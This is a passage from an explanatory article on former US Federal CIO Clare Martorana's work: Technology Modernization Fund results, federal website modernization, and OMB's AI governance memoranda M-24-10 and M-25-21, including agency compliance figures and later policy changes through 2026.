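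Six completed projects had run long enough for GAO to compare their savings with the forecasts, and four fell short. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had expected to save $48 million by moving off an old mainframe but will save nothing, because the migration and the new cloud system cost more than planned. The board approved all four before 2021, so the shortfalls reflect the fund's early forecasts more than Martorana's choices. Agencies had cancelled seven other projects by June 2025. GSA's administrator objected that GAO's total left out costs that agencies had avoided. GAO agreed that including them would raise the total, but its legal mandate is to report savings.

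Martorana said in January 2025 that the Technology Modernization Fund could help the next administration make changes faster "if it continues to get funded". The fund also needed legal authority to make new investments. That authority lapsed in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. Congress restored it in January 2026, but only until 30 September, according to GovCIO Media's *Technology Modernization Fund Awaits Congress’ Next Move*. A stopgap law then extended it to 11 December, according to Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

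The board has used the extra time to fund four new projects, worth about $83.4 million, at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). Two build on investments from Martorana's time, a generative AI project at State and an airline complaints system at Transportation. The largest, at $52.3 million, will replace an old payroll system at Agriculture whose code fewer and fewer programmers understand.

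### Websites and online forms

A 2018 law, the 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act, required agencies to modernize their websites and digital services. OMB did not issue its main instructions for carrying out the law, memorandum M-23-22, until 22 September 2023, halfway through Martorana's third year. Agencies had to list their websites and digital services in an inventory, and OFCIO had them name an official to lead the work. Together with related memoranda on accessibility and government web addresses, M-23-22 called on agencies to modernize their sites, turn paper forms into online ones, make services usable by people with disabilities, and use shared government tools instead of building their own.

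Martorana had argued for this since 2021, when she wrote in a White House post that agencies should organize around users and services instead of information systems. She told the House in 2022 that the government still did much of its business mainly on paper. At the time, newly married people could change the name on their Social Security card online in only five states.

OFCIO reported in 2024 that more than 3,500 federal websites had improved in the previous year. It did not say what counted as an improvement or how many sites had got worse. The office had expanded its automated scans of website performance, so the figure may include technical changes that few visitors would notice. It also reported 1.7 billion visits a month, but that doesn't show the sites were good, because people who need a tax form or a benefit have to use them anyway.

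The results from individual agencies are more specific. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention archived more than 65 per cent of its outdated or inaccessible web material. The Internal Revenue Service's rewritten pages for first-time taxpayers drew over 100 million views in a month. VA's mobile app was rated 4.8 out of 5 in 2022, which comes closest to showing what users thought, but that was a year before M-23-22. None of these figures shows how many people were able to do what they came to do. Martorana's team at OPM had tried to measure that by counting failed sign-ins.

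## Rules for federal AI and the change of administration, 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave OMB's director 150 days to issue guidance to agencies on the government's own use of AI. OMB published a draft within days and received 196 comments from companies, associations, interest groups and individuals, according to Federal Budget IQ.

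Martorana and Conrad Stosz, the director of AI in her office, explained the draft to agencies' technology managers on 11 December. Martorana and Stosz (2023) wrote in *The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know* that the government had "a distinct responsibility to identify and manage AI risks" when it used AI for decisions with serious consequences for people.

OMB issued the final version, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days. Shalanda Young, OMB's director, signed it because the order had assigned the task to her, not the Federal CIO. It is unclear how much of the text Martorana wrote. Her office's role is clearer, because Stosz worked there and a FedScoop award profile credited her team with delivering guidance to carry out the order.

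Martorana also chaired the council of agencies' chief AI officers (CAIOs), according to Global Government Forum's *US federal CIO Clare Martorana on ‘human-centred policymaking’*. OMB planned to use the council to share templates, testing methods and good examples, so that no agency had to work out the new rules alone.

### What M-24-10 required

The memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave agencies a series of deadlines:

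- **27 May 2024:** Every agency had to name a CAIO. The 24 largest also had to convene a governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the CAIO as vice-chair.
- **24 September 2024:** Every agency had to publish a plan for complying, or a statement that it did not use AI covered by the rules and did not expect to.
- **1 December 2024:** Agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it.
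- **28 March 2025:** The 24 largest agencies had to publish an AI strategy.

Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. From 2024 they had to mark the uses that affected rights or safety and describe how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list their uses individually.

An agency classified a use of AI by asking whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action. An appendix listed purposes for which the agency had to presume an effect on rights or safety. The agency's chief AI officer could set that presumption aside for a particular system only after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

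For AI in these categories, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the people most affected, how the system might fail and the quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI. It also had to test the AI in conditions close to real use and arrange an independent evaluation.

The memorandum did not cover national security systems or most research, and the safeguards did not apply to the intelligence agencies or to products that an agency was only considering buying. OMB could grant a particular use one extension of up to a year if the agency applied before 15 October 2024. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

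M-24-10 made the CAIO responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks, and let the same official waive the rules for a system without OMB's approval. The CAIO had to report each waiver within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allowed.

OMB followed this with M-24-18, a memorandum on how agencies should buy AI, in the autumn of 2024.

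### The disability adjudicators' tool

In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025) gave the Social Security Administration's disability program as one example of AI in public benefits. The agency was using AI to help its adjudicators decide claims faster and more consistently.

Social Security is one of the 24 largest agencies, so it needed a CAIO and a governance board by May 2024 and a compliance plan by September. It also had to list the tool in its inventory and classify it. Disability decisions clearly matter to applicants, so the difficult part of classifying it was judging how much adjudicators relied on the AI. The tool's output is arguably not a principal basis for the decision if it only finds relevant pages in a long medical file, but it probably is if the tool recommends an outcome and adjudicators usually agree. Martorana's post does not give the tool's classification.

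For a rights-impacting tool, M-24-10 would have required Social Security to check, for instance, whether the claims used to develop it resembled current claims. The agency would also have had to test the tool with working adjudicators and have it evaluated independently. Without an extension or a waiver, adjudicators would have had to stop using the tool on 1 December until that work was complete. If the agency decided that the tool was not rights-impacting, M-24-10 required none of these safeguards.

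### How far agencies complied

On 15 January 2025, days before she left, Martorana reported that 37 agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. The departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security and the Interior accounted for half of those uses. About 46 per cent were for internal work such as finance, personnel, procurement and cybersecurity. Health and medicine made up 13 per cent, and public services and benefits 9 per cent. Agencies had developed about half of the uses themselves.

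Martorana wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" since 2023. Some of the increase may come from fuller reporting, because the federal AI inventory counts the uses that agencies report, and 2024 was the first year under M-24-10's reporting rules.

About 220 of the uses, or 13 per cent, could affect the public's rights or safety. By 16 December 2024, two weeks after the deadline, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of these and independent evaluations for more than 70 per cent. Martorana said OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", but did not say how many, or whether agencies had stopped using any AI that missed the deadline. Nearly half of the uses that could affect rights let people contest the result or choose a human instead.

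Those figures come from the agencies' own reports. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from Stanford University, independently checked the earlier steps in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. They searched public sources on 266 agencies up to 20 October 2024, read the agencies' compliance plans and budget requests, and interviewed some CAIOs anonymously. They looked separately at 35 large agencies, made up of the 24 largest and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees.

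| Step | All 266 agencies | 35 large agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly named a CAIO | 80 (30%) | 33 (94%) |
| Published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI | 55 (21%) | 30 (86%) |

The low figure for naming CAIOs may understate compliance, because M-24-10 required agencies to give the name to OMB but not to publish it. The figure for plans is harder to excuse, because agencies had to publish those. The 24 largest agencies all published their plans, though five were late.

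The record was still much better than under a 2019 order on AI, for which only 5 of 40 agencies had published the required plans. Wang and colleagues also noted that GAO found the responsible agencies had fully carried out all 13 requirements it checked from Biden's order that were due in March 2024.

The plans varied in quality. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI. Twenty-five reported developing guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but only 14 specified safeguards for it and 9 explained how those safeguards worked.

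Few agencies had created a new job for the CAIO. Of the officials they named, 89 per cent already had another senior post, and only one came from outside government. Wang and colleagues questioned whether people with two jobs could give AI enough attention. About 65 per cent of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding for fiscal year 2025. The Defense Department requested $435 million, and the other agencies that asked for funding requested an average of $270,000 for the CAIO's office.

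The study ended six weeks before the deadline for safeguards, so it cannot confirm Martorana's figures of 80 and 70 per cent. At least for large agencies, it does support her broader claim that they had built much of what they needed to govern AI.

### Her views on AI

When a reporter asked Martorana what she was proudest of, she named the AI work, according to Washington Technology's *OMB releases federal tech impact report as Biden admin winds down*. She said it had "the most significant and lasting impact" and called it foundational, citing the compliance plans, better public inventories and AI training for federal employees. These examples all involve preparing agencies to use AI, rather than services that AI had already improved.

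She also expected the work to continue after the election, although Donald Trump had promised to rescind Biden's order. She pointed out that the inventories had begun under Trump and called the effort "a baton-passing relay race". She said her office's job had mostly been "the implementation and oversight", and she could not imagine that stopping. In *Driving Digital Transformation Across Government for Lasting Impact*, Martorana (2024) likewise wanted progress that could continue "from year to year and across administrations".

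Martorana told Global Government Forum that agencies were "all over the spectrum" in their experience with AI. She wanted chief AI officers (CAIOs) to build a system in which AI was not just the CIO's concern, because "it's everyone's job to manage the risk related to it". But in the Stanford study, 29 per cent of the CAIOs that agencies had named were also CIOs.

Her inventory post and her interviews on leaving office were about AI inside government. In them she did not discuss how companies develop AI or the dangers that more capable systems might pose to the public. M-24-10 was also limited to AI inside government and did not govern how agencies regulate other people's AI.

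### The change of administration

Martorana left in January 2025 with the rest of the Biden administration. In her exit interview with Global Government Forum, she said it was frustrating to know the solution to a problem and then face a "long, arduous journey" to complete it. She also urged her successors to learn from smaller countries that had modernized their services, to avoid repeating the same mistakes. In the Washington Technology interview, she advised the incoming team to "look at the data first" and then meet the people already doing the work.

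President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. M-24-10 stayed in force because OMB had issued it separately. Trump signed a new order on removing barriers to AI on 23 January, and OMB replaced M-24-10 on 3 April with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

The new memorandum, M-25-21, kept most of the old structure. Agencies still need a CAIO, a compliance plan and a yearly inventory, and OMB still runs a council to coordinate them. Agencies must also apply minimum safeguards to the riskiest uses of AI and stop any whose risks they cannot properly reduce. MeriTalk reported that the memorandum closely followed the Biden guidance.

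"High-impact AI" replaced the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. The emphasis moved towards faster adoption. A White House fact sheet described CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates", and agencies had 180 days instead of a year to write their AI strategies. M-25-21 also directed agencies to favor American AI products and to let agency heads delegate decisions about accepting risk.

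M-25-21 removed some of M-24-10's protections. Its list of high-impact uses leaves out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent, which were both on the old list, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. M-24-10 had also made CAIOs responsible for promoting equity and asked agencies to pay particular attention to underserved communities. M-25-21 has more general language about protecting civil rights and preventing unlawful discrimination.

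The deadline for safeguards moved to April 2026, which gave agencies about 16 more months for any use that had missed the original date. M-24-10 had already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, although Brookings presented public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement.

Martorana's prediction was therefore largely right, although some of what lasted did not depend on Biden. Trump ordered the first inventories in 2020, and Congress later wrote them into law. The compliance plans also stem from a 2020 law. The CAIOs are better evidence for her claim of lasting impact, because Biden's order first required every agency to have one, and that requirement remained after the order ended.

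Gregory Barbaccia, who succeeded Martorana as Federal CIO, said in the White House (2025) announcement of the new policy that agencies had "a widening gap in adopting AI", which he blamed largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. Three months earlier, Martorana had reported that agencies' use of AI had more than doubled. Both could be true if companies were adopting AI even faster, but Barbaccia gave no figures in the announcement.

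The US Digital Service, where Martorana had started in government, changed more than the AI rules did. The order that renamed it the United States DOGE Service, after Trump's Department of Government Efficiency initiative, also set up a temporary organization within it, due to end on 4 July 2026. The wider federal technology workforce also shrank. Thousands of technologists left the government in the period before Barbaccia's departure, according to Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*.

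### The post and the rules in late 2026

Barbaccia left at the end of August 2026 and returned to the data-analysis company Palantir. The White House chose Carter Farmer, CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to replace him, according to unnamed sources in FedScoop's *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (2026). Barbaccia welcomed the choice on the record, and the EPA had already advertised Farmer's old job. Farmer is therefore probably the Federal CIO now, but there appears to be no public confirmation that he has taken office.

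Farmer said in 2025 that people often adopt AI without asking the right questions, and that many problems do not need it. He has also encouraged agencies to reuse one another's work, much as Martorana did with proposals to the Technology Modernization Fund.

M-25-21 remains the main rule on how agencies use AI, and a companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how they buy it. The council that Martorana chaired also continues, and the CAIO Council's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council* describes its membership. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to keep listing their AI uses every year and to report on widely used commercial AI and any waivers.

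Newer rules deal mainly with purchasing. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires contracts for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to make suppliers follow principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and give employees a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum, M-26-04, dates from 11 December 2025 and expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. According to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026), GSA has since added its own terms for buying AI, effective 19 October 2026, including some changes that industry groups had requested.

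DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that the State Department has told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not in legal language. The Department of Health and Human Services has an acting "chief super intelligence officer", according to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.

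Agencies still have to decide which AI uses need the extra safeguards, and OPM, where Martorana was once CIO, has interpreted that category narrowly for federal hiring. In August 2026 it advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants, or to check quality before a job offer, probably doesn't need closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).
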